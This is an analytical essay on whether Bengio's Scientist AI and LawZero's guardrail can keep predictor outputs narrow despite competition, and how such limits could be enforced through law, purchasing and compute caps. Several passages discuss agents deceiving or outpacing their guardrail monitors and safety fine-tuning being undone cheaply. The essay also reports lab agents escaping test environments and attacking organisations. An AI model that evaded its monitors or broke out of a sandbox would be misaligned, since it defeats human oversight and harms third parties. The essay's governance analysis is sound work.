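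Other critics on the forum argued that a system that only reads records will always be behind one that can experiment, because causes can't be learned from correlations alone. A reader replied that some simple assumptions help a great deal, such as that causes come before effects and that people usually describe causes correctly. The records also include millions of experiments that people have run. Still, the critics identified another commercial reason to build the loop, since each action it takes is a small experiment. Bengio and colleagues allow developers to use what happened after a deployment as data in a later training run, provided they don't select predictors by how well things turned out. A company with millions of agents in use would collect far more of this data than one that sells only answers, and would be more tempted to break that condition.

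A critic also worried that an agent more intelligent than its guardrail could deceive the guardrail about an action's purpose. This concern applies mainly when a separate AI proposes the actions and the predictor only vetoes them, an arrangement that Bengio and colleagues allow. In the clinic loop, the predictor estimates both success and harm, so there is no more intelligent agent trying to deceive it. But a company that already has a capable agent will probably prefer to add a guardrail, because replacing the agent would cost much more.

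### Demand for agents

The abstract of Bengio's talk *Avoiding Uncontrolled Agency with the Scientist AI* lists the commercial value of automating human tasks as one force behind the rapid rise in agents' abilities. One measure of that value is how much paid work agents can finish. The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, October 2025) gives AI agents real freelance projects and counts how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent at the time succeeded on 2.5% of projects, but agents have become much more capable since then.

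The index measures ability, which directly affects demand. When agents finished one project in 40, a customer lost little by buying only advice. If an agent can finish two in five, the customer can get much of the work done without hiring anyone. On its own, a system that returns only probabilities would score zero on the index, because a client who has paid for a finished project can't use probabilities in its place.

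Companies also sell consumers agents that can browse the web, send email and make purchases through the accounts a user connects. Someone who wants a flight can now have an agent book it instead of only getting advice about flights.

A developer that puts its predictor in a guarded loop can compete for these customers, but competition then pushes it to loosen the guardrail. In the clinic example, a threshold of 1 on each action means an average wait of two weeks, compared with 1.4 weeks for a rival without a guardrail. Raising the threshold to 3.5 cuts the wait to 1.4 weeks as well. This takes one edit to the scaffold and no new training, and the customer sees only that the agent has become faster. The chance of a leak from the chosen action rises from 2% to 20%, and the patients bear most of that added risk.

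## Where have narrow outputs lasted?

Several widely used AI predictors have kept the same narrow kind of output for years. Weather models still produce grids of numbers, AlphaFold still produces protein structures, and the classifiers that screen chatbot conversations still mostly return a label. Google Maps, which Karnofsky used as his example of a tool, has instead widened its range of outputs.

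### Weather and proteins

GraphCast, which Google DeepMind published in 2023, takes two recent snapshots of the global atmosphere and predicts the state six hours later. It feeds each prediction back in to forecast up to ten days ahead. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, which supplies many national weather services, has run its own AI model alongside its physics-based one since February 2025. Software reads most of this output. For example, a power company's program uses forecast wind speeds to estimate how much electricity its turbines will produce. Human forecasters read the rest and decide whether to issue warnings. Since 2023, developers have added sets of forecasts that show the range of possible outcomes, but these are still numbers on a grid.

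AlphaFold 2 (2021), another Google DeepMind model, takes a protein's sequence of amino acids and returns a position for each atom and a confidence score from 0 to 100 for each amino acid. The main users of its output are biologists and drug designers. A chemist looking for a place where a drug could bind might rely on a pocket that scores 95 and ignore a stretch that scores 40, which may have no fixed shape. AlphaFold 3 (2024) added DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs, but it still returns positions and confidence scores.

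Neither output is narrow when measured in bits. GraphCast predicts 227 quantities at about a million points, or roughly 236 million numbers for each six-hour step. A protein of 300 amino acids has about 2,400 atoms, not counting hydrogen. Recording three coordinates per atom at 10 bits each takes 72,000 bits, more than the upper limit for a 4,000-token trial protocol. The true information content is much lower, because neighbouring places have similar weather and physics rules out most arrangements of atoms. These products have kept a fixed format, but not a small one. They show that customers will accept a system that never writes prose, but are weak evidence of whether customers would accept a cap of 10 bits.

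Narrow models such as the weather forecaster GraphCast are weak evidence of restraint by developers. GraphCast can't write a paragraph or book a flight, so its developers gave up nothing by leaving those out. A general predictor such as the Scientist AI could answer questions about what to write or do, and its operator would have to keep refusing to use that ability.

Other people have built wider services around both kinds of model. Google announced in November 2025 that its newer weather model was supplying forecasts to its chatbot, Gemini, which can discuss them with users. Protein designers generate thousands of candidate molecules and keep those that AlphaFold predicts will fold and bind as intended. A company could use the same selection method to pick the most effective letter to patients. AlphaFold's scores help determine which molecules a laboratory makes, even though AlphaFold has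 no goal and its output has not changed.

### Classifiers that screen chatbots

Companies that run chatbots often add a separate classifier to check what users send, what the model replies, or both. Meta's Llama Guard, first released in December 2023, returns "safe", or "unsafe" with a code for the type of harm. A 2024 version has 14 codes, so a verdict with at most one code carries less than 4 bits of information. A program reads the verdict and allows or blocks the message.

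The few bits a classifier outputs can be very useful. In early 2025 Anthropic tested classifiers on 10,000 artificial attempts to get dangerous information from one of its models. The classifiers cut the share of attempts that succeeded from 86% to 4.4% and required about 24% more computing.

These classifiers resemble the Scientist AI more closely than AlphaFold does, because Meta could have kept a wider output and chose a narrow one. It started with a general language model that could write essays, then trained it to return verdicts. The choice was easy, though, because a customer who wants essays can get them from the chatbot the classifier screens.

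Even so, people have asked for reasons. *From Evaluation to Guardrails*, a 2026 post from Mozilla.ai, describes how guardrails used to be proprietary classifiers, which outsiders could observe only through unexplained refusals. It argues that guardrails need as much testing as the models they protect, and that open guardrail models make independent tests possible. Some newer classifiers also apply a policy that the customer writes in ordinary language. One of them, OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, outputs its reasoning as well as its verdict. The reasoning can go to the engineers who maintain the policy, but the program that blocks messages needs only the verdict, so the output it acts on has stayed narrow.

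### Google Maps since 2012

Karnofsky liked Google Maps because it calculated a route, displayed it and left the driving to the user. In 2026 Google added to Maps all three things that restricted predictors leave out.

In March, Daniel (2026) announced in *How we're reimagining Maps with Gemini* that Google Maps would describe the trade-offs between routes, such as a longer trip with less traffic versus a faster one with a toll. The post also introduced Ask Maps, which answers questions in conversation. For example, someone can ask where to charge a phone without queuing for coffee, and the reply takes into account places the person has searched for or saved.

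With the November update, Ask Maps can also write a plan for an afternoon of shopping or a drive across several states, according to Steele (2026) in *Google Maps expands Ask Maps with itineraries, list search, and appointment booking*.

Google Maps has also begun to act for its users. Starting in March, they could book restaurant tables through Ask Maps. In August, Google added food orders, hotel searches, a memory of past conversations and an optional link to the user's Gmail, according to Engadget's *Now you can chat with Google Maps to order food*. Google added appointments in November. Users still take some of the final steps themselves. Digital Trends' *Google Maps is getting dangerously good at planning your day* reports that the AI can fill the cart for a meal, but the user pays on the partner's platform. For a hotel, the user clicks through to a partner's website.

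Google Maps now converses with users and takes limited actions for them. Explanations, plans and actions did not arrive in that order, because Google announced table bookings and explanations of trade-offs together. It isn't clear that rivals forced the change. Google presents the new features as conveniences, and because its map is very popular, it has its own reasons to keep people in the app.

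The part of Maps that finds routes still does much the same thing as in 2012, while Gemini handles the conversation. So a narrow predictor can last inside a service that is no longer narrow. The restriction still helps guard against a hidden goal in the route-finder, because the route-finder can only return routes. But it doesn't limit what the service might say or do through Gemini, so people have to trust Gemini for that.

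### Which conditions seem to matter

Four conditions might explain why some outputs stay narrow: software or specialists read them, they lead straight to a decision, the domain is narrow, and somebody is liable if the system oversteps. The table compares the cases on the three conditions easiest to judge.

| Predictor | Main readers | Leads straight to a decision? | Narrow domain? | Output in 2026 |
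|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI weather models | Software and forecasters | Sometimes | Yes | Numbers on a grid |
| AlphaFold | Biologists and design software | Rarely | Yes | Positions and confidence scores |
| Screening classifiers | Software | Yes | No | A label, sometimes with reasons |
| Google Maps | The public | Yes | Yes | Conversation, plans, orders and bookings |

Among these cases, only the type of reader matches whether the output stayed narrow. The breadth of the domain does not, since maps had a narrow domain and their output widened, while classifiers judge text on any subject and have stayed mostly narrow. Whether people can act on the output immediately does not match either. They could with maps, but a protein structure usually leads to months of work rather than a decision, and AlphaFold's format has lasted.

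Narrow outputs have plausibly lasted because of what their users need. A program that expects a number in a certain place breaks if it gets a paragraph, so a format becomes hard to change once enough software depends on it. Specialists have their own ways of finding explanations and writing reports. Members of the public don't, and they want one product that does the whole job. For weather, they mostly use an app or a chatbot that somebody has built on top of the forecast.

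Lenders and their software read credit scores, but American law requires lenders to give reasons to the people they turn down, so the score alone is not enough. A narrow output is therefore more likely to stay narrow when the people it affects have no right to an explanation, though that is not a reason to prefer it.

Liability seems to keep some outputs narrow and widen others. It may help explain why Ask Maps leaves payment to the user, although Google's agreements with its partners could explain that equally well. In lending and medicine, legal duties push developers to supply more explanation. A developer that fears lawsuits might therefore keep its system from taking actions but have it produce more text.

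Four cases can't establish any of this, and a search in 2026 for narrow products that lasted leaves out those that widened or disappeared. A fairer test would list the predictors on sale in, say, 2016 and count how many have since added text or actions, or disappeared. More importantly, none of the four is a general-purpose predictor at the frontier of AI, so none shows what happens when a developer that could sell a leading chatbot or agent offers only probabilities.

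### LawZero's plan for a guardrail

LawZero's first product, the Scientist AI's guardrail, would do a similar job to the screening classifiers. Be Giant names Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini among the systems whose actions it would check. This is a promising use for a restricted predictor because software would read its probability estimates and act on them immediately. However, its domain is very broad, since an agent may do almost anything that software can do.

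The plan assumes that companies will build agents. In *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, a talk from April 2025, an audience member asked Bengio (2025) how to convince the leading companies not to develop them. He answered, "We're not going to be able to do that," and said the companies think their survival is at stake. They could adopt a guardrail without stopping. In an interview with 80,000 Hours a year later, he said companies were much more likely to adopt an add-on than a new way of training.

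Bengio also acknowledged there that a guardrail is "a kind of agentic thing", since it decides whether to let an action through. Its only goal is to avoid dangerous actions, and people set the threshold. But no one reviews the decision before it takes effect, so even in LawZero's most cautious product, the predictor's number controls whether an action goes ahead.

LawZero's money has come mainly from philanthropists and governments. In April 2026 Bengio put the philanthropic total at about US$35 million. In July the chipmaker NVIDIA donated computing resources, which LawZero said it would use to train and evaluate core components of the Scientist AI. In September LawZero announced up to C$300 million from Canada and Germany to pay for more researchers, an office in Berlin and dedicated computing infrastructure in Canada. Canada's share is C$150 million and Germany's is €100 million, according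 to TVN24's *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI*.

Adoption of LawZero's guardrail has not begun. As of early December 2026, it does not appear to have reported a customer, a pilot or a test of a working guardrail, and LawZero plans to demonstrate its first products in 2027. In July, Patriquin (2026) reported in *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* that LawZero had about 40 staff and had not settled on a final product. Catherine Saine, a LawZero vice-president, hoped to work with companies including Cohere, a Canadian developer of language models. She also thought LawZero might eventually offer a completely new model as an alternative to ChatGPT or Claude.

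Bengio told 80,000 Hours that most of the freely available models his team at LawZero tried in early experiments got worse on standard tests after even a little further training of any kind. He suspects their developers had fitted them too closely to those tests. Until LawZero finds a way around this, it will struggle to show customers that its training makes a model more honest without making it less capable.

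### Does a guardrail escape competition?

A company that adds a guardrail can still sell its agent, so customers have no reason to ask the guardrail for drafts or bookings. This removes much of the pressure that changed Google Maps, but the guardrail then has to keep up with the agent.

When LawZero launched, Bengio said it was really important for the guardrail to be "at least as smart" as the agent it monitors, as quoted in TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*. His reason, given in his 2025 talk, was that the monitors companies already have are weak and powerful agents will eventually overrun them. He said that using the best agents as monitors doesn't solve the problem, because a monitor that can deceive can't be trusted.

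This requirement means that guardrails have to keep up with the race to build better agents. If the best agents improve every few months, a guardrail that matched them in January may be too weak by summer. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that hundreds of millions of dollars would be enough for a proof of concept, but that training a full-scale model from scratch would take billions. The new government money is in the hundreds of millions. LawZero expects companies to pay for the rest once they have seen the proof of concept, which would make it dependent on the firms whose agents it wants to check. Fine-tuning a company's own model into a guardrail would avoid most of this cost, but the guardrail would lack the mathematical guarantee and might share some of the agent's faults.

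Wiblin was less demanding in the same interview. As he understood it, Anthropic used its Mythos model to monitor Mythos because it had found weaker models worse at the job. He thought a less intelligent monitor would still be useful if it had been built very differently, and Bengio agreed. Suppose a company's own monitor misses 10 harmful actions in 100 and LawZero's misses 30. If the misses are independent, only 3 in 100 get past both. Adding a second copy of the company's monitor instead would still let 10 through, because it would have the same blind spots.

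That calculation works for accidents, but not for an agent that searches for actions both monitors misjudge. As Bengio says, a weaker guardrail is therefore worth adding now to reduce the risk somewhat and gain time, but it gives much less protection against the future agents that worry him most.

False alarms give companies another reason to loosen a guardrail, besides the delays in the clinic example. An agent might take 200 actions to finish a job. If the guardrail blocks one harmless action in 1,000, it interrupts about 18% of jobs. If it blocks one in 100, it interrupts about 87%. Customers would notice those interruptions long before any harm the guardrail had prevented. If a company responds by raising the threshold, the guardrail still returns a single number but blocks fewer actions.

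Insurance might counter competitive pressure. Patriquin reports that major insurers have balked at covering losses caused by AI. If they covered these losses only for companies with an independent guardrail, a strict threshold could save a company money. Nobody has yet announced such terms for the Scientist AI.

Because LawZero is a nonprofit, it can accept losing customers, which gives it less reason than a company would have to add features they want. Its executive director, Sam Ramadori, told Patriquin that the staff would open champagne if other companies' models became so safe that nobody bought LawZero's.

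Yet LawZero plans to go beyond the guardrail. In its July release, LawZero described agents built on the predictor as a current research direction. In highlights from his interview on the EA Forum, Bengio says such an agent is the next step after the guardrail.

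## Could a restriction be enforced on every developer?

LawZero can keep its own outputs narrow as long as it has funding, but it can't stop customers from going to a company whose AI writes drafts and makes bookings. In the two-developer game, a developer held back only if it lost more than it gained by widening its outputs. To make every developer hold back, someone has to impose that loss and detect which developers have widened their outputs. Both tasks depend on where in the system the restriction is applied.

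### Four places to put a restriction

A developer can build a restriction into the training, as LawZero plans to do by never rewarding the predictor for the effects of its answers. It can build one into the weights, the numbers a network learns, for example by giving the network a final layer that produces a single number. It can put one in the serving interface, the code on the developer's computers that receives questions and returns answers. Or it can leave the restriction to the customer's code and forbid customers by contract from building a loop that acts on the answers.

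| Where the restriction sits | Who can remove it | What removal takes | What an inspector can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Anyone with the weights | Further training | Training code, data and logs, if the developer hands over the real ones |
| Weights | Anyone with the weights | A new final layer, or brief extra training | The number of outputs, and answers to test questions |
| Serving interface | The operator, or anyone with the weights | A few edited lines of code | Whatever the public service returns |
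| Customer's code | The customer | An afternoon of programming | Nothing, unless the customer opens its systems |

Further training can be cheap compared with the original run. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported in 2025 that the reinforcement learning behind its R1 reasoning model cost about $294,000, on top of about $6 million for the base model. The ratio might be similar for a company that obtained a predictor's weights and wanted to train it on results.

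Learned refusals can be even cheaper to remove. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues undid GPT-3.5 Turbo's safety training with 10 examples, for less than $0.20, using OpenAI's own fine-tuning service. A predictor whose final layer produces one number would take more work to convert, because it would have to learn to write.

A limit on a predictor's outputs is the easiest restriction to inspect, but also the easiest to undo. An inspector can send a public service a hundred questions and confirm that every reply is a number, but the operator can remove the limit the next morning. A restriction built into the training is harder to undo, but nobody can reliably tell from a finished network how its developer trained it.

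Companies already put restrictions in several places. According to the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Anthropic trains its model Claude to follow a written constitution and has blocked it from helping make nuclear or biological weapons, and the company's contracts prohibit some military uses. Bengio and colleagues listed further options in 2025, such as giving an agent knowledge of only one field, limiting its actions, or letting it plan only a short way ahead. Narrow knowledge is probably the hardest of these to undo, because someone has to supply the missing data and train the network on it.

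### Open weights and copied models

If a developer publishes its model's weights, or someone steals them, anyone with a copy can write a new interface that shows every explanation trace, removes the guardrail or adds a loop. A rule about serving interfaces then has to bind everyone with a large enough computer instead of a handful of companies, and the copies can't be recalled.

A rival can also copy much of a predictor's predictive skill without seeing its weights, through distillation, which means training one model to reproduce another's answers. Suppose a rival asks the predictor a million questions at a cent each, then trains its own chatbot to give the same probabilities. For $10,000 plus the cost of training, the rival gets a chatbot that has some of the predictor's accuracy and can still write and act.

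The safety argument doesn't apply to the chatbot, because the chatbot keeps whatever goals its earlier training gave it. As with rebuilt drafts, a cap on the size of each answer barely helps. A cap of 100 questions a day would still let a rival with 100 accounts collect a million answers in 100 days. The predictor's developer would have paid for the careful training and lost part of the commercial advantage from it.

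### Voluntary restraint

The simplest hope is that companies will restrain themselves. The best recent evidence on whether they will, and on how buyers respond to restrictions, comes from Anthropic's training delay and its dispute with the Pentagon. But Anthropic sells chatbots and agents, and neither case concerns a system that returns only probabilities.

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of text. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the delay will last at least six weeks, and longer if Amodei is not satisfied with progress on safety by then. He called six weeks substantial because American AI companies are rarely more than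 a few months ahead of one another.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks the effect will be small. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports the group's estimate that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, and says this is probably slightly too low. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, so every 17 days of delay postpones these capabilities by only about one day.

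Another of Amodei's promises may achieve more. Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making later models more capable. Lifland estimates that doing this throughout the period of fastest progress would delay AI that can fully automate AI research by about two weeks, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. The waiting period is more like an output restriction than the training delay is, because it limits how a company uses a finished model's answers.

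Outsiders would struggle to check either promise. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that Anthropic chose the original date, decides when the safety work is good enough, and draws its own line between capability research and safety research. The post accepts that Anthropic delayed something, because the company mentioned the delay in an October securities filing and a false statement to investors carries legal risk.

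The delay also did no visible damage to Anthropic's business. Its existing products stayed on sale, and its shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the announcement, although index funds had to buy them that day for unrelated reasons. A company that limited its outputs to probabilities would lose features that customers already use, and would see the effect on its sales within weeks. The delay is therefore weak evidence that companies would accept a restriction that costs them sales.

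In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that good practices spread through what he calls a race to the top. When recruits join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Such a race could plausibly spread a testing method or access for outside evaluators, which are easy for a rival to adopt. It seems much less likely to spread a product that does less. Two months earlier, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) warned that commercial incentives can spur a race to the bottom.

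### Pressure from buyers

A large customer can enforce a restriction by refusing to buy systems that lack it. But in 2026 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the US Department of War, used its buying power against restrictions.

In February, Anthropic refused to relax its contractual bans on using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and domestic surveillance. In March, the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. According to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, the designation ended Anthropic's military contracts and barred other defence contractors from using its technology.

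On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the designation by two votes to one. The statute covers the risk that someone will sabotage or otherwise manipulate a product to deny or disrupt its use. The court noted that restrictions in Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. There was also a dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation then under way. The majority concluded that the Pentagon had ample support for treating Claude as a security risk. It also rejected Anthropic's free-speech claim, finding that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on regulation.

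In August a federal judge in California struck down a parallel designation under a different law, but that ruling left this one in force. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court probably will, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, reported that on 18 November the government urged the court to refuse.

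The court considered only Claude, but I think its reasoning could also count against a restricted predictor. The Scientist AI's scaffold returns "noprediction" when the estimated risk of harm is too high, and a user in the middle of an operation couldn't know in advance when that would happen. A buyer that regards a supplier's built-in refusals as a security risk has the same reason to reject the Scientist AI.

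Anthropic kept its limits and says the exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in business, yet it raised about $81 billion when it listed its shares in November. A rich company with many other customers can afford to lose one, but a small developer that sold mainly to governments would find that loss much harder to absorb. LawZero might too, since its expansion relies partly on money that Canada and Germany have promised.

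Governments could also use the same purchasing powers to keep outputs narrow. Howard and Lerman (2026), in *DeepSeek Order Raises Stakes For AI Supply Chain Diligence*, describe supply-chain authorities as an increasingly important tool and cite new federal restrictions on DeepSeek. But these powers are about national security and cybersecurity, so a government would need to show why a system that writes paragraphs threatens either. A purchasing rule also binds only companies that want to sell to the government.

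### What European law allows

A law can bind every developer that sells in a market. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to investigate the makers of general-purpose AI models, order corrective measures and impose fines under the EU's AI Act (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Companies can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed it, but Meta has not.

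According to the European Commission's *Article 93* page, the Commission can ask a company to meet its obligations under the AI Act, to reduce a systemic risk if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Fines can reach 3% of the company's worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The EU AI Act sets no general limit on the form or length of a model's output. Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* explains that the Act classifies high-risk systems by their intended use and the most powerful models by their capabilities and potential impact. A model's autonomy, its access to tools and the ease of removing its safeguards can all add to its systemic risk. A predictor without tools should therefore look safer to the Commission, but the Act doesn't require anyone to build one.

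The outputs that the Act bans can be very narrow. It prohibits systems that use only a personality profile to predict whether a person will commit a crime, and it bans some kinds of social scoring. It classes credit scoring as a high-risk use. A system that outputs only a single probability could therefore break these rules even if a chatbot that writes novels might not.

The Commission's first big test concerns agents. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked Hugging Face during testing, and Anthropic later reported that Claude had reached the internet during tests and attacked three organisations. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that the Commission plans to open formal proceedings against both companies as early as December, though it may wait until January. The Commission received the companies' replies to its questions on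 24 November (KultureGeek, *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*), and a spokesperson said it was still assessing them (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

Lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies to these incidents, because it exempts research and both companies were running tests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question in October, and Constantin (*‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026) reported that lawyers were contesting the Act's reach. The Commission holds that a company's duties begin with a model's large pretraining run and last until the model is retired. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares (*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, 2026) that the Act is product legislation, built around the moment a company puts something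 on the market. People familiar with the planned investigations think the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

If a law restricting outputs covers only products, a developer could sell a predictor that returns numbers and let its own staff use a version that writes code and runs experiments. The product would comply, and the company's research would still benefit from the wider outputs.

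Even a clear power to withdraw a model may not achieve much. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a company can say it has shut the model down and is using another. He suggested that regulators clarify which safeguards they could demand, possibly including limits on a model's internet access until its maker has solved the safety problems. Such limits would restrict an output channel of a single model after something had gone wrong.

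The Commission also depends on companies to report incidents. According to Soares, it has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a required report about an incident in May, when the company's models left a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software.

### Professional rules on outputs

Some laws governing particular professions limit what an AI system may produce. Illinois's 2025 Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act forbids licensed therapists to let AI hold therapeutic conversations with clients, make therapeutic decisions by itself, or detect emotions or mental states. Therapists may use AI to help with scheduling and billing, and to draft treatment plans that they then review and approve. Companies may not offer therapy to the public through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. Each violation can bring a fine of up to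 $10,000. Nevada passed a similar law the same year, with fines of up to $15,000.

The Illinois rules depend on what an output is about and who receives it, not on its length. A therapist's software that returned nothing but a 0.64 probability that a client was depressed would probably break the ban on detecting mental states, while a ten-page treatment plan is legal once the therapist has approved it.

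Illinois can enforce these rules because therapists can lose their licences and clients can complain. Enforcing them against a general chatbot that people confide in, without anyone calling it therapy, is much harder. Regulators in other fields also want different things from AI. The FDA's rules on medical software, for example, push developers to give reasons along with a score. A general predictor would have to satisfy all these regulators, and none of them has a reason to keep its outputs narrow everywhere.

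### How large a penalty has to be

A rule also needs a penalty that outweighs the profit from breaking it. Karpf (2026) makes this point in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* about Amodei's plan for independent monitoring of AI companies. Amodei compares the monitors to bank regulators, but Karpf replies that bank regulators have an effect only because serious government penalties back them up.

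In the two-developer game, a developer gains 15 by widening its outputs. If regulators have a 30% chance of detecting this and fine the developer F, the expected fine is 0.3F. Widening stops being worthwhile when

0.3F > 15, so F > 50

A fine of 50 would take everything a developer earns when both developers restrict. If widening also raises the gain to 55 by bringing in new customers, the fine has to exceed 183.

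Private contracts make detection hard. Suppose a developer has 1,000 customers and secretly gives ten of them drafts as well as numbers. An inspector who examines 35 randomly chosen customers has a 30% chance of finding at least one of the ten. To raise the chance to 90%, the inspector has to examine about 205. The fine then needs to exceed 16.7 instead of 50.

Evaluators who work inside a company could find secret contracts more easily than an inspector who samples customers, and they could also see the versions of the predictor that the company reserves for its own staff. They would still not see what customers do with the answers. Amodei wants a law requiring every frontier company to give such evaluators roughly the access an employee has, and Lifland supports this.

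These figures make the European fine look small. A company with annual sales of €10 billion faces a maximum fine of €300 million. With a 30% chance of detection, the expected fine is €90 million, or 0.9% of sales. If adding drafts and actions to a predictor raised the company's profits by more than €90 million, the fine wouldn't deter it. The €15 million minimum matters more for a small company. With sales of €100 million, its maximum fine is 15% of sales, and its expected fine at the same chance of detection is 4.5%.

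Withdrawal from the market is a stronger threat. If the large company makes a fifth of its sales in Europe, losing that market for a year would cost it €2 billion in sales, or €600 million after allowing for the chance of detection. But the Commission would have to be willing to use this power against American companies, which President Trump has already accused the EU of targeting.

### Restricting agents as a class

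Several proposals would regulate agents but not the form of a predictor's answers. In *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Science, 2024), Cohen, Kolt, Bengio and colleagues argue that tests can't establish the safety of a sufficiently capable agent that plans over long periods to reach a goal, because the agent might recognise the test and behave well until it ended. They therefore want governments to stop developers from building such agents. Regulators would decide which capabilities are too dangerous, estimate the computing power and other resources an agent would need to acquire them, and control those resources.

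A predictor that only estimates probabilities does not meet this definition, however long its explanations are. A predict-and-choose loop built around it could meet the definition, since the loop selects whichever plan best serves its goal. But regulators who monitored only large training runs would see the predictor's training and miss the loop, which somebody could write later on an ordinary computer.

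In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, argues that AI is most dangerous when it combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence. He wants companies to build tools that lack at least one of these, and he would cap the computing power used to train and run any one system. Developers' liability for harm would follow a sliding scale, strictest for systems that are high in all three qualities and lighter for those that are clearly weak, narrow or passive.

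Placing the strictest liability on AI systems that are general, intelligent and autonomous would come close to charging developers for widening a predictor's output channels. A Scientist AI predictor would be general and intelligent but not autonomous, so a company that connected it to a loop would add autonomy and take on that liability. In the two-developer game, this would increase the company's own share of the harm, so it might decide against the loop without an inspector having to find it. Liability deters the company only if victims can trace the harm to it and it can pay.

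Bills that define the AI systems they cover by capability would treat narrow and wide outputs alike. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Such a ban might well cover a superintelligent predictor that answered only yes or no.

A government could also regulate training methods, for example by restricting reinforcement learning on tasks that take weeks in the outside world. Bengio wrote in September that effective governance and a different training framework could correct the misbehaviour of current agents. Such a restriction would address the source of hidden goals more directly than a limit on outputs, but inspectors would have to read training logs and trust that they were complete.

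### Are chips and agents easier to check than outputs?

Many enforcement proposals focus on computing power because chips are physical objects that an inspector can count. A few companies make the most advanced chips, and a large cluster needs a building and a great deal of electricity. But the code that decides whether a user gets a number or a page of text leaves no trace outside the developer's and customer's computers.

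*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) applies this idea to a treaty. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which was called the Singularity Institute when Karnofsky evaluated it. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Members would move any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips into facilities that inspectors could monitor.

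The limit on clusters is so low because it makes a large training run slow enough for somebody to notice. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a training run might use 40% of that. At that rate, sixteen chips would need almost five years to reach 10²⁴ operations. A cluster of 10,000 chips would get there in less than three days, and an inspector who visited once a month could easily miss it, so large clusters would need continuous monitoring.

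Computing power is a poor guide to what a system may output, though. The same chips can train a predictor or an agent, and a cap on training applies to both. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, probably took more than ten times the proposed limit. Under that cap, LawZero couldn't train a predictor to match the agents that companies have already built, even though it wants to use the predictor to check them. If predictors were exempt, inspectors would again have to work out from a developer's records which kind of system it was training.

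Better methods also weaken a fixed cap. If they cut the computing power needed for the same ability to a third each year, a model that needs 10²⁴ operations today will need about 10²³ in two years. The draft treaty therefore also restricts some AI research, but compliance with that is much harder to verify than a count of chips.

A cap can work everywhere only if rival countries accept it. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, so it would probably need an international deal. He wants the United States to pause AI research and development first, partly to show China that it is serious. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable because he believes authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, though he favours international coordination on safety. The two disagree about whether a deal is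 achievable, and nobody has negotiated one that could settle the question.

Rules on agents are easier to monitor than rules on outputs. When a predictor releases a paragraph instead of a number, only the developer and the customer know. But an agent that pays a supplier, sends an email or logs in to a hospital's system leaves a record with somebody other than its developer. A bank could require agents to identify themselves and refuse payments from those without a licence.

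However, an agent's activity can look just like its owner's if it works through the owner's accounts. A company can also keep a person in the process for appearance's sake. If the law required human approval for every action, one employee might approve 200 actions an hour, or one every 18 seconds. The records would show a tool with a human in charge, even though the employee had no time to find out what most of the actions would do.
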